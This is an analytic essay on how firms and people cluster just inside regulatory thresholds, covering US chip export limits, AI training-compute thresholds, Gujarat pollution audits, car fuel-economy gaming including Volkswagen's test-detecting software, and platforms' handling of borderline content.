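In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy for some more powerful chips. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence to export them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

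AMD's MI325X lies just inside both limits, although AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before they existed. AMD advertised about 2,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,800, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Judged only by its closeness to the limits, the MI325X would look even more like a chip tailored to a rule than the H20 does.

| Chip | Specification | Limit | Chip's figure | Gap below limit | Came first |
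|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed, GB/s | 600 | 400 | 33% | Limit |
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% | Limit |
| H20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 2.9 | 9% | Limit |
| MI325X | TPP | 21,000 | 20,800 | 1.0% | Chip |
| MI325X | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 6,500 | 6,000 | 8% | Chip |

The rule names AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200 as examples of the chips it covers. The accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), traces the policy to President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow exports of the H200. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a rule written for that chip alone could have set a much lower limit. The rule does not explain why the limit is 21,000, but officials most likely wanted a round number that also included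 the MI325X.

The rule also makes it less attractive to design another H20. Its summary restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The operative text does not repeat that condition, but it limits exports of each chip to China and Macau to half the amount that US customers have received since the chip went on sale. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero. Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment.

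A company could still design a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and sell it in both the United States and China. Such a chip might qualify under the operative text, but the summary suggests it would not. Either way, its maker would have to find American buyers for a product weaker than the best available. The 50 percent cap is also a limit, and an exporter with more Chinese orders than it can fill has a strong incentive to ship right up to it.

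The January policy still appears to be in force in December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records do not confirm any deliveries. The bureau's broad new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Its summary covers foreign data centres, exports to five more countries and checks on chip factories, but does not mention any change to the 21,000 limit.

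The November rule creates a new threshold. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over several connected buildings. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule's precise starting date would help researchers test for clustering just below 12 million, provided that they can find out how much computing power data centres were selling to Chinese firms before November.

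### Training-compute thresholds

Other laws set thresholds for the computation used to train an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

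A developer that expects its training run to land slightly above one of these thresholds has a motive to trim it. Nobody appears to have published data on whether developers do this, so any claim that models cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 is still a prediction.

The thresholds are notches, but a leading laboratory that wants to train with ten times the limit would lose far more by staying under it than it would spend on compliance. Any cluster is more likely to consist of smaller developers, because the legal duties make up a larger share of their costs.

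Such a cluster would be hard to find because many developers do not disclose their training compute, and outsiders have to infer it from the hardware, the training time or the model's size. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. Errors of that size would spread a sharp cluster across both sides of the threshold.

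The small number of models is another obstacle. Suppose an analyst has exact figures for 20 models in a narrow band around the threshold, and that without the rule each would be equally likely to fall on either side. At least 15 would have to fall below the threshold for the imbalance to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in one direction or the other, more than a tenth of the time.

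An analyst would also have to rule out the explanation that fits the MI325X. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. Most earlier models were below 10^25 because their developers had less money and hardware, regardless of the Act. A convincing study would compare models planned before and after the threshold became known. It could also use developers that do not offer their models in Europe as a comparison group, since they have no reason to stay below the 10^25 threshold.

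## Separating real compliance from favourable readings: emissions and fuel-economy tests

Even when a rule clearly caused a cluster, the firms may have changed their conduct or only their readings. Telling which the French companies had done required payroll records. Someone running a computer simulation can record both, but a regulator usually has only the reading and needs a second measurement that the firm had no reason, or no opportunity, to influence.

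Pollution and fuel economy offer some of the best evidence on whether firms actually stop just inside a limit, because anyone with the right instrument can measure them again. If the second set of measurements also clusters just inside the limit, the firms did stop there. If it doesn't, either someone falsified the first set or the firms behaved differently during the official measurement.

### Auditors in Gujarat

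In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and then reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but even the auditors and the plants agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

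Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors, judged against the colleges' readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit,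 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants had no warning that anyone might repeat their work, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. For particulate matter, which has a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the colleges' readings were very different from the auditors'.

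| Particulate reading, old system | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| From 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75 percent of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The repeat measurements count against two innocent explanations for the auditors' figures. Plants might have cut their emissions until they just complied, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case the repeat measurements should also have clustered below the limit, and they didn't. Random variation doesn't explain the difference either. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so random variation should have scattered both sets of readings equally.

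Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days, so some of the gap may reflect a real but temporary clean-up. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the repeat measurements also contained more very low readings than the audits did, and plants had no reason to pollute more during an audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a sample, even at a clean plant. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance under the new system, yet their reports were much more accurate.

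Across all air and water pollutants, 56 percent of the repeat readings at plants under the old system were within the limits. The auditors reported a further 29 percent as compliant when they were not. At that rate, ten repeat readings chosen at random would have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one false report. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence, and the case against the auditors rests on the whole distribution.

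### Honest readings and a smaller change in conduct

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The share of particulate readings just below the limit fell from 73 to 39 percent. The colleges found only 14 percent in that range at the same group of plants, so some auditors were still understating pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The researchers introduced random assignment, higher pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but that comparison was not randomized.

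About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group made the average effect larger. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations.

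The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, from a base of 57 percent, and a rise that small could easily be due to chance. Plants reduced their pollution, but few came within the limits, because the biggest cuts were at plants that had been far over the limits.

The regulator's penalties are a likely explanation. Under the rules, the limit was a notch, since any violation could lead to closure. In practice, the regulator used its severest responses, a closure warning or an order to disconnect the electricity, less than 10 percent of the time for plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, and over 70 percent of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, while the worst polluters had a strong reason to clean up.

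More accurate measurement therefore shrank the cluster just below the limit in the auditors' reports without creating one in the plants' actual emissions. A regulator who judged the reform by the number of compliant reports would have thought it made pollution worse. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary of Duflo and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had warned that the benefits might fade if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

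### Cars redesigned to reach a better category

Carmakers can improve a car's fuel-economy rating by changing the car itself. The US Gas Guzzler Tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for a car just below that, with higher charges at each further step down. Fuel-economy labels create smaller steps because they round to whole numbers, so 29.5 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their ratings to land just on the better side of both kinds of step.

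A small change to the gearing, tyres or engine settings can provide the last tenth of a mile per gallon needed to meet a threshold. If the change also works on the road, the driver saves a little fuel. But the ratings come from laboratory tests, and the cluster alone can't show how much of the improvement also occurs on the road.

Japanese carmakers changed the weight of their cars, which the regulator had never meant to influence. Japan sets lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, in steps, and each company has to meet its targets on average across the cars it sells. Under the older of two schedules, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for one at 1,520 kilograms, so a few extra kilograms could lower a car's target by almost a fifth.

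*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined the car models on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. Under the older schedule, there were 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as the fitted curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. The extra models were all in the ten-kilogram bin starting at each threshold, so the companies must have been able to control weight very precisely. When the government introduced a schedule with different steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds.

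Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of models in response to the rule. They assume that no car moved up by more than one step, so the true increase could be larger. Their weight data come from the transport ministry rather than from a separate weighing, but anyone could expose a false weight by putting the car on a scale.

The carmakers therefore did change their cars, but for the worse. Heavier cars use more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. An inspector who reweighed every car would have found nothing wrong, and would have had to look at fuel use and accidents to see the problem.

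Ito and Sallee calculated the cost of the danger using an American estimate of how a car's weight affects its chance of being involved in a fatal accident. An extra 110 kilograms raises that chance by about 0.02 percentage points over the car's lifetime. With each life valued at $9.3 million, the cost is $2,026 per altered car. If 10 percent of the roughly 5 million new cars sold in Japan each year are heavier because of the rule, the annual cost is about $1 billion, and each year's new cars will cause roughly 100 extra deaths.

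These figures are rough. Another draft by Ito and Sallee puts the cost at $1,500 per altered car and $700 million a year. The 10 percent is also a share of models rather than sales, so the annual total assumes the altered models sell as well as the others.

The weight steps exist because a single target would require much bigger and more expensive improvements from heavy cars than from light ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets worked better than a single target when companies could not trade credits earned by beating their targets, even though the added weight cancelled part of the benefit. If companies could trade, a single target would spread the costs more efficiently and give them no reason to add weight.

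### The gap between the laboratory and the road

Until 2017, European carmakers measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions with a 20-minute laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of gentle accelerations and steady speeds. The rules let them prepare the car in ways that improved the result, such as fully charging the battery first. Engineers also knew the sequence in advance and could tune a car to do well on it.

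Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on these ratings. After that, EU emission standards and national car taxes began to reward low figures. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with fuel consumption on the road and found what they call "startling increases in gaming". The rise followed the new incentives, as one would expect if the incentives caused it.

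Laboratory and road figures can differ without any gaming, because drivers use air conditioning, carry luggage and sit in traffic, none of which was part of the test. But if these were the only causes, the gap should have stayed fairly steady. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, estimated that it grew from about 8 percent for new cars in 2001 to about 39 percent in 2017.

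As the gap between official and road emissions grew, the official figures overstated how much new cars had improved. Average official emissions of new cars in the EU fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 to about 118 in 2017, a cut of 31 percent. Adding the ICCT's gap for each year gives road emissions of about 184 and 164 grams, a cut of 11 percent, which is roughly a third of the official reduction.

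Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers gained on balance from the gaming of fuel-economy tests, even though they pay for the extra fuel. Gaming a test costs less than improving a car, and competition leads carmakers to pass some of the saving on to buyers as lower prices. Misleading ratings also harm buyers by steering some of them to the wrong car. In an earlier version of the paper, Reynaert and Sallee found that this loss was about a tenth of the price effect under many plausible assumptions.

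The result comes from simulations and counts only the effects on buyers. It leaves out the people harmed by the extra emissions, who get no discount in return. The earlier version also suggests why gaming spreads. A policy that rewards good ratings roughly triples a company's gain from gaming when all its competitors are honest.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen went further than tuning its cars for the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so road conditions alone could not explain Volkswagen's results.

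In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully during a test, but on the road it switched to settings that let through up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

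This differs from stopping just inside a limit because the limit had almost no effect on how Volkswagen's cars behaved on the road. During the test, the company could choose any emissions level, including one comfortably below the limit, so, as with pollution on unmonitored days, there need not have been a spike just below it.

The laboratory readings were also accurate. A second analyser would have given the same readings for the Volkswagen cars, because their emissions were low during the test. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second person taking samples beside the auditor would have exposed the invented numbers. Repeating an official test can catch a false record, but it can't catch a machine that detects the test. Catching such a machine requires a second measurement under conditions that it treats as ordinary use.

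### What the newer tests changed

The EU began replacing its old laboratory test in September 2017, and a year later the new one applied to nearly all new cars. The new test is longer and faster, has stricter rules on preparation, and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. The gap between official and on-road emissions narrowed, but the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20 percent more CO2 on the road than their official figures.

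Carmakers briefly had a reason to raise their emissions readings. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline, so a higher baseline would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission reported that some companies were declaring higher emissions than they had measured, and that some had run tests with an empty battery or with the fuel-saving stop-start system switched off. In response, EU officials based the 2021 figures on measured values.

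That episode makes the later trend harder to interpret. The ICCT estimated that the gap for German cars under the new test grew from about 8 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2022, but part of the increase may have come from companies no longer inflating their official figures. The ICCT used fuel records that drivers volunteered, which may be why its estimates are lower than the Commission's.

The Commission's figures come from fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The meters record all of a car's driving, so there is no separate test for software to recognize. But carmakers supply the meters and would have more reason to distort the readings if future targets depended on them. Using a second measurement for enforcement therefore makes it less trustworthy.

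Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap. The Commission found that those registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. The campaign group Transport & Environment later put the ratio at nearly five for cars registered in 2023. Much of the difference comes from the formula for the official figure, which credited carmakers with far more battery driving than owners actually did. A carmaker could therefore comply without cheating on the test. Since 2025 the EU has been phasing in a formula that assumes less battery driving.

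For nitrogen oxides, the EU added a test on public roads with a portable analyser, much like the equipment that exposed Volkswagen. New models have had to pass it since 2017. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, later reduced to 1.43 times. The test makes Volkswagen's method much harder to use, but it covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car that is clean within that range may still pollute more outside it.

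| Case | What clustered | Did conduct change? | How researchers could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old system | Reported pollution, just below the limit | Mostly not; 59 percent of particulate readings were over the limit | Unannounced repeat measurements |
| US fuel-economy ratings | Ratings, just on the better side of tax and label steps | Possibly; the ratings alone cannot show it | Road measurements would be needed |
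| Japanese car weights | Weights, at the start of easier classes | Yes, but cars became heavier | Clusters moved with the steps |
| European CO2 ratings to 2017 | No cluster needed; official figures fell | Partly; about a third of the official cut was real | Drivers' fuel records |
| Volkswagen diesels | No cluster needed; cars passed the test | Only during the test | Portable analysers on the road |

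## Judging a limit that has no number: borderline content on platforms

Weighing a car is enough to tell which Japanese weight class it belongs to, but social media companies write most of their rules in words. In 2018, Facebook banned posts that glorified violence or celebrated other people's suffering, and its reviewers had to decide case by case what counted as glorifying. Companies use the term "borderline content" for posts that come close to breaking such a rule but don't break it.

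Anyone looking for clustering near a rule of this kind needs a measure of how close each post is to breaking it. The companies have one because they train classifiers, programs that score how likely each post is to break a rule. But they rarely share the scores with researchers, and the people who write the posts don't see them.

### Zuckerberg's claim and remedy

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on how the company policed posts, which Facebook (2020) later sent to a Dutch working group on misinformation. He wrote that wherever the company drew the line, people engaged more (through clicks, comments and shares, for example) with posts that came close to it, even when they said afterwards that they disliked them. He said this happened in almost every category, and that photos of people in revealing clothes got more engagement than tamer ones, as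 did offensive posts that fell just short of Facebook's definition of hate speech.

Zuckerberg illustrated the claim with a chart. The horizontal axis runs from harmless posts, through the policy line, to prohibited ones, and the vertical axis shows engagement. The curve stays low across most of the permitted range and then climbs steeply just before the line. A second chart shows what Facebook wanted to achieve, with the curve falling towards zero as it nears the line. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, remarks that the two charts "look mathematical but are not". They are sketches of an idea, without data that a reader could check.

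Facebook would get from one curve to the other by training classifiers to recognize borderline posts and showing those posts to fewer people, with smaller audiences the closer a post came to the line. Removal is a notch, because a post that crosses the line loses its whole audience at once. Zuckerberg's remedy adds a gradual penalty that starts before the line.

Whether the remedy works depends on how steep the penalty is. Suppose posts are scored from 0 (bland) to 100 (at the limit), and the share of viewers who react rises steadily from 1 percent at 0 to 2 percent at 100. Each post normally reaches 100,000 people, but the platform can start reducing the audience at a score of 60.

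| Level of post | Reactions with no reduction | Reactions if the audience is 10% smaller at the line | Reactions if the audience is zero at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 900 |
| 95 | 1,950 | 1,779 | 244 |

With no cut in reach, a creator who wants reactions does best just inside the line. The 10 percent cut is too small to change that, because the extra interest outweighs the lost viewers. With the steepest cut, the creator does best at 60, where the cut starts, so even a successful penalty gives creators a new level to aim for, though with milder posts.

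Some people had suggested that Facebook ban more content. Zuckerberg replied that this would leave the incentive in place, since engagement would also rise towards the new line. This follows if people react more to more provocative posts across the whole range, because the permitted posts with the most engagement are then always those just inside the line. Moving the line in the example from 100 to 80 would still leave creators best off just inside it, but with milder posts and about 1,800 reactions instead of 2,000. Zuckerberg's claim could also mean that a ban makes nearby posts more attractive. In that case, a post at level 79 would become more popular once the line moved to 80. Facebook could find out by comparing engagement with similar posts before and after a rule change, but he does not mention such a comparison in the note.

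### Whether engagement rises near the line

Posts will cluster at the line only if those near it attract more engagement, creators respond by making more of them, and creators know the line well enough to stop just inside it. Zuckerberg offered evidence only about engagement. It came from Facebook's own research, and he gave no figures, sample sizes or explanation of how the company measured a post's distance from the line. The claim was unflattering to Facebook, which makes it a little more credible, but it also supported the policy he was announcing.

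YouTube's head of engineering reported the opposite about its site, writing in a post on how recommendations work that the company had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average than others. He wrote that far more videos claim the Earth is flat than claim it is round, but that the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average. When YouTube began showing people less tabloid-style content, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on that content.

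The two companies may both be right, because they measured different things. A post can provoke many angry comments without holding anyone's attention for long. YouTube also counts misinformation as borderline, so a dull video about a miracle cure may be close to the line. The comparison of views is weak in any case, because YouTube had been recommending flat-Earth videos less since 2019, which would lower their views however engaging they were. YouTube also had a reason to play down the appeal of borderline videos, since critics accused it of profiting from them.

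An independent test would need data on each post's distance from the line, how many people saw it and how many of them reacted. No outside researcher appears to have published such a test. Zuckerberg's claim is plausible, but it rests on one company's word, and another company with similar data disputes it.

### Whether creators move towards it

The evidence on creators comes from outside the companies, but most of it is descriptive. In *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?* (2026), Dylan Moses, who used to work on harmful and dangerous content in YouTube's trust and safety team, describes what prank creators do. YouTube bans pranks that make people believe they are in imminent danger. Some creators stay well clear of that rule, for example by taking over the intercom in a Walmart. Others confront strangers in the street and provoke them into aggressive reactions.

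Viewers tire of the same joke, so each creator tries something slightly more provocative than the last, and the pranks progress from intercoms to fake thefts and kidnappings. Moses calls these steps "micro-escalations". The aggressive pranks come closer to breaking the rule, but they can stay up if reviewers see them as comedy, particularly when nobody gets hurt and the creator reveals that the scene was staged.

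This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from someone who saw the videos that YouTube had to judge. But it includes no counts of videos over time and no comparison with creators who had less to gain. Moses writes that the milder pranks get tens of thousands of views within hours and the more aggressive ones get about a hundred thousand in a day, but those rates could easily be the same. Competition for novelty would also push creators to escalate even if YouTube had no rule. To show that the rule matters, a researcher would have to find that the escalation tends to stop just short of it.

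There is better evidence that some people write with the rules in mind. In *The need for greater transparency*, Rogers (2025) reviews research on extremist posts and cites studies of users who choose coded wording to avoid breaking platforms' policies. These users leave out explicit calls for violence and the names of banned groups, or present the message as a joke, but sympathetic readers still understand it.

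Coded wording is closer to the false headcounts in France than to a factory that cuts its emissions. Dropping a threat changes a user's conduct, but replacing it with a code word mainly lowers the classifier's score, because the post still means the same to its audience. The studies Rogers cites show that people do this, but not how common it is or whether the reworded posts cluster near any particular line.

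Posts can also become borderline without anyone changing them. Rogers notes that platforms' tolerance shifts with politics and events, so a post that one company bans may be borderline at another, or may have been borderline at the same company a few years earlier. An analyst who found many posts just inside a new line would have to check whether they were already there before the platform drew it, like the AMD chip that happened to fall within the United States' 2026 export limits.

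### A search for clustering in Facebook comments

The only direct test for clustering comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), a study of whether deleting a comment changes what people write afterwards. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the team had access to 412 million comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022.

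Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scored each comment from 0 to 1. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff, so only readers who chose to display all comments could see them. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cutoff and warned the people who wrote them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments up to five percentage points below each cutoff with comments up to five points above it, giving most weight to the closest ones. A comment just below the deletion cutoff should be much like one just above it, except that Facebook was far more likely to delete the higher-scoring one.

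A comment that scored below the cutoff could still be deleted if other users reported it, and one that scored above it sometimes stayed up because other systems protected it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the cutoff by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 10 to 60 percent at the cutoff and the average number of later violations falls from 0.30 to 0.25, each deletion prevents an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 violations.

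This comparison, like any around a cutoff, fails if people can choose their side. If experienced troublemakers could see their scores and reword each comment until it fell just below the cutoff, any later difference between the two groups might come from who was in them, not from deletion.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not think this was a realistic danger, but they checked for it with McCrary's test. They found no significant break in the number of comments at either cutoff, and their plots of the scores show no pile-up. One of the main comparisons included about 162,000 people near the deletion cutoff and 723,000 near the hiding cutoff, so a large break would have been easy to detect.

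This is evidence against clustering at the classifier's cutoffs, but only weak evidence about clustering at the rule as people understand it. Commenters could not see their scores, so they had neither the knowledge nor the control needed to produce a sharp cluster. Someone who carefully phrased a threat to stay within the written policy might have received almost any score. Most commenters also earn nothing from their comments, unlike professional prank creators. McCrary's test could also have missed a broad hump of comments around the cutoff.

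Deletion did change behaviour among people with no recent violations. Those whose comments Facebook deleted had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted over the next week, roughly half the average of 0.23 for similar people just below the cutoff. They also posted about 4.6 fewer comments at first, against an average of 13, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after three weeks. The reduction in violations lasted for the full four weeks the study covered.

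In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also led other people to break the rules less often. In longer threads, the researchers found no significant effect, perhaps because fewer people had seen the deleted comment.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its writer did next. The estimated effect was 0.007 more violations per person in the following week, with a margin of error that included zero. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's remedy, which relies on people noticing that provocative posts reach fewer readers and then changing what they write. Facebook sent a warning when it deleted a comment, but a person whose comment it had merely hidden might never have found out. Professional creators watch their audience figures closely and may respond more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different cutoff, and that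 it protects readers even if the writer learns nothing.

### YouTube's 70 percent figure

The best-known evidence that recommending borderline videos less works is about viewers. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would make this change. That December, in a post titled *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, it said that more than 30 changes had cut the time people spent watching such videos by an average of 70 percent.

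YouTube's 70 percent figure covers only viewing in the United States that came from recommendations of channels to which the viewer did not subscribe. It leaves out viewing that came from searches, links or subscriptions. It compares the average for September 17 to October 14, 2019 with the level in January, when the changes began. The Washington Post opened its report with a much broader claim, a 70 percent cut in the time that American viewers spent watching borderline videos. It also noted that YouTube had not released the underlying figures.

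A large cut in borderline viewing from recommendations can mean a much smaller cut in total borderline viewing. If recommendations from unfamiliar channels had supplied 40 percent of borderline viewing in January, cutting that portion by 70 percent would have reduced the total by 28 percent, provided that nobody found the same videos another way. YouTube did not publish the real share. It later said that most views of borderline videos came from other sources, but that would be expected after such a cut and does not show how large the share was before.

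YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline. Outside evaluators rated a sample, with up to nine opinions on each video, and YouTube trained classifiers on their ratings to judge the rest. If a creator reworded a video so that the classifier no longer flagged it, the video would keep its recommendations and might go uncounted in the statistics. Some of the 70 percent drop could therefore come from creators disguising their videos better. An outsider could check by asking new evaluators to rate a random sample of recommended videos from both periods without showing them the classifier's scores.

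Even if the whole reduction in viewing was real, it would not show that creators had moved away from the limit. YouTube changed which videos it recommended, so viewing would have fallen whether or not creators changed what they made. The company gave no figures on how many borderline videos people uploaded before and after the change.

### A second limit that creators can't see

In the worked example, the steepest penalty made 60 the best level for a creator. A platform that reduces the reach of borderline posts therefore has two limits, one where removal begins and one where the reduction begins. It usually publishes a rule only for removal.

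Gillespie mainly criticizes reduction for being hard to see. When a platform removes a video, the creator gets a notice and viewers can see that it's gone. A video that the platform has stopped recommending looks the same as before, and its creator can't tell what audience it would otherwise have had. Reach depends on who saw the video early, what else was in the news and many other chance events, so there is no normal level for comparison. Some users conclude that the platform is secretly suppressing them, which they call shadowbanning.

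Gillespie also objects to placing posts on a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable. Real posts do not fit on one, and treating them as if they did makes a company's choices look like facts about the posts. He argues that reduction lets companies act against material without writing an explicit policy or reporting what they have done. It may also let them keep earning money from posts they publicly deplore.

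YouTube replies that borderline videos cost it money, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. It says it leaves the videos up because misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what it includes. Gillespie accepts that flexibility helps against people who design posts to get round the rules. Facebook responded to complaints about secrecy with *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021), which lists the kinds of post it demotes. The list told creators which categories to avoid, but they still could not look up the score at which demotion began or whether their own posts had been affected.

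Some secrecy may be necessary. Colombia's officials learned to produce scores just under the cutoff after the government gave them the formula, and a creator who knew exactly where reduction began could aim just short of that point. But creators who can't tell they have crossed a limit have no reason to move back from it, so a completely hidden penalty can't give them the incentive Zuckerberg described. Rogers suggests that platforms notify users of reductions and explain how they define borderline content, while holding back details that would help people evade detection.

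Platforms still commonly reduce the reach of content without announcing it. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, reports that YouTube has begun to recommend copied short videos less. The company did not say when the change started or when a channel could recover, and it gave creators no screen where they could check their status. The policy concerns originality rather than harm, but creators have the same difficulty finding out whether it affects them.

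### Effects on people far from the line

A rule can also change what is written by people who were never close to breaking it. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, use a mathematical model to show how this could happen even if a platform removes only abusive posts and treats all political views alike. They do not test the model on data.

In the model, readers dislike abuse and posts from the other political side. A reader's response to a civil post is a random number between −1 and 1, minus a penalty if the writer belongs to the other side. The reader likes the post if the result is zero or more, and reacts with hostility if it is at or below some negative level.

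Suppose the penalty is 0.8, hostility starts at −0.5, and 70 percent of users belong to the majority side. A civil post from the majority gets 38 likes and 37 hostile reactions per 100 readers. An equally civil post from the minority gets 22 likes and 53 hostile reactions, because most of its readers are on the other side.

When the platform removes abusive posts, readers see more of the civil ones. If each remaining post reaches 120 people, the majority writer's likes and hostile reactions still roughly balance, but the minority writer gets 37 more hostile reactions than likes, up from 31. Writers who expect this may decide not to post. Bao and Liu find that moderation discourages the minority when the two sides dislike each other strongly and differ greatly in size.

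As motivation, they cite what happened after Reddit banned several abusive communities in 2020. Some formerly abusive users became more active, but most users, especially the less abusive ones, posted less or stopped. This fits the idea that moderation can silence people it did not target, but it could also have simpler causes, such as people losing the forum where their friends were.

The Facebook data can't settle the question either. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people whose comments Facebook deleted were soon posting about as much as before, but the study included only people who had written something close to a cutoff, so it left out anyone who stays silent for fear of hostility.

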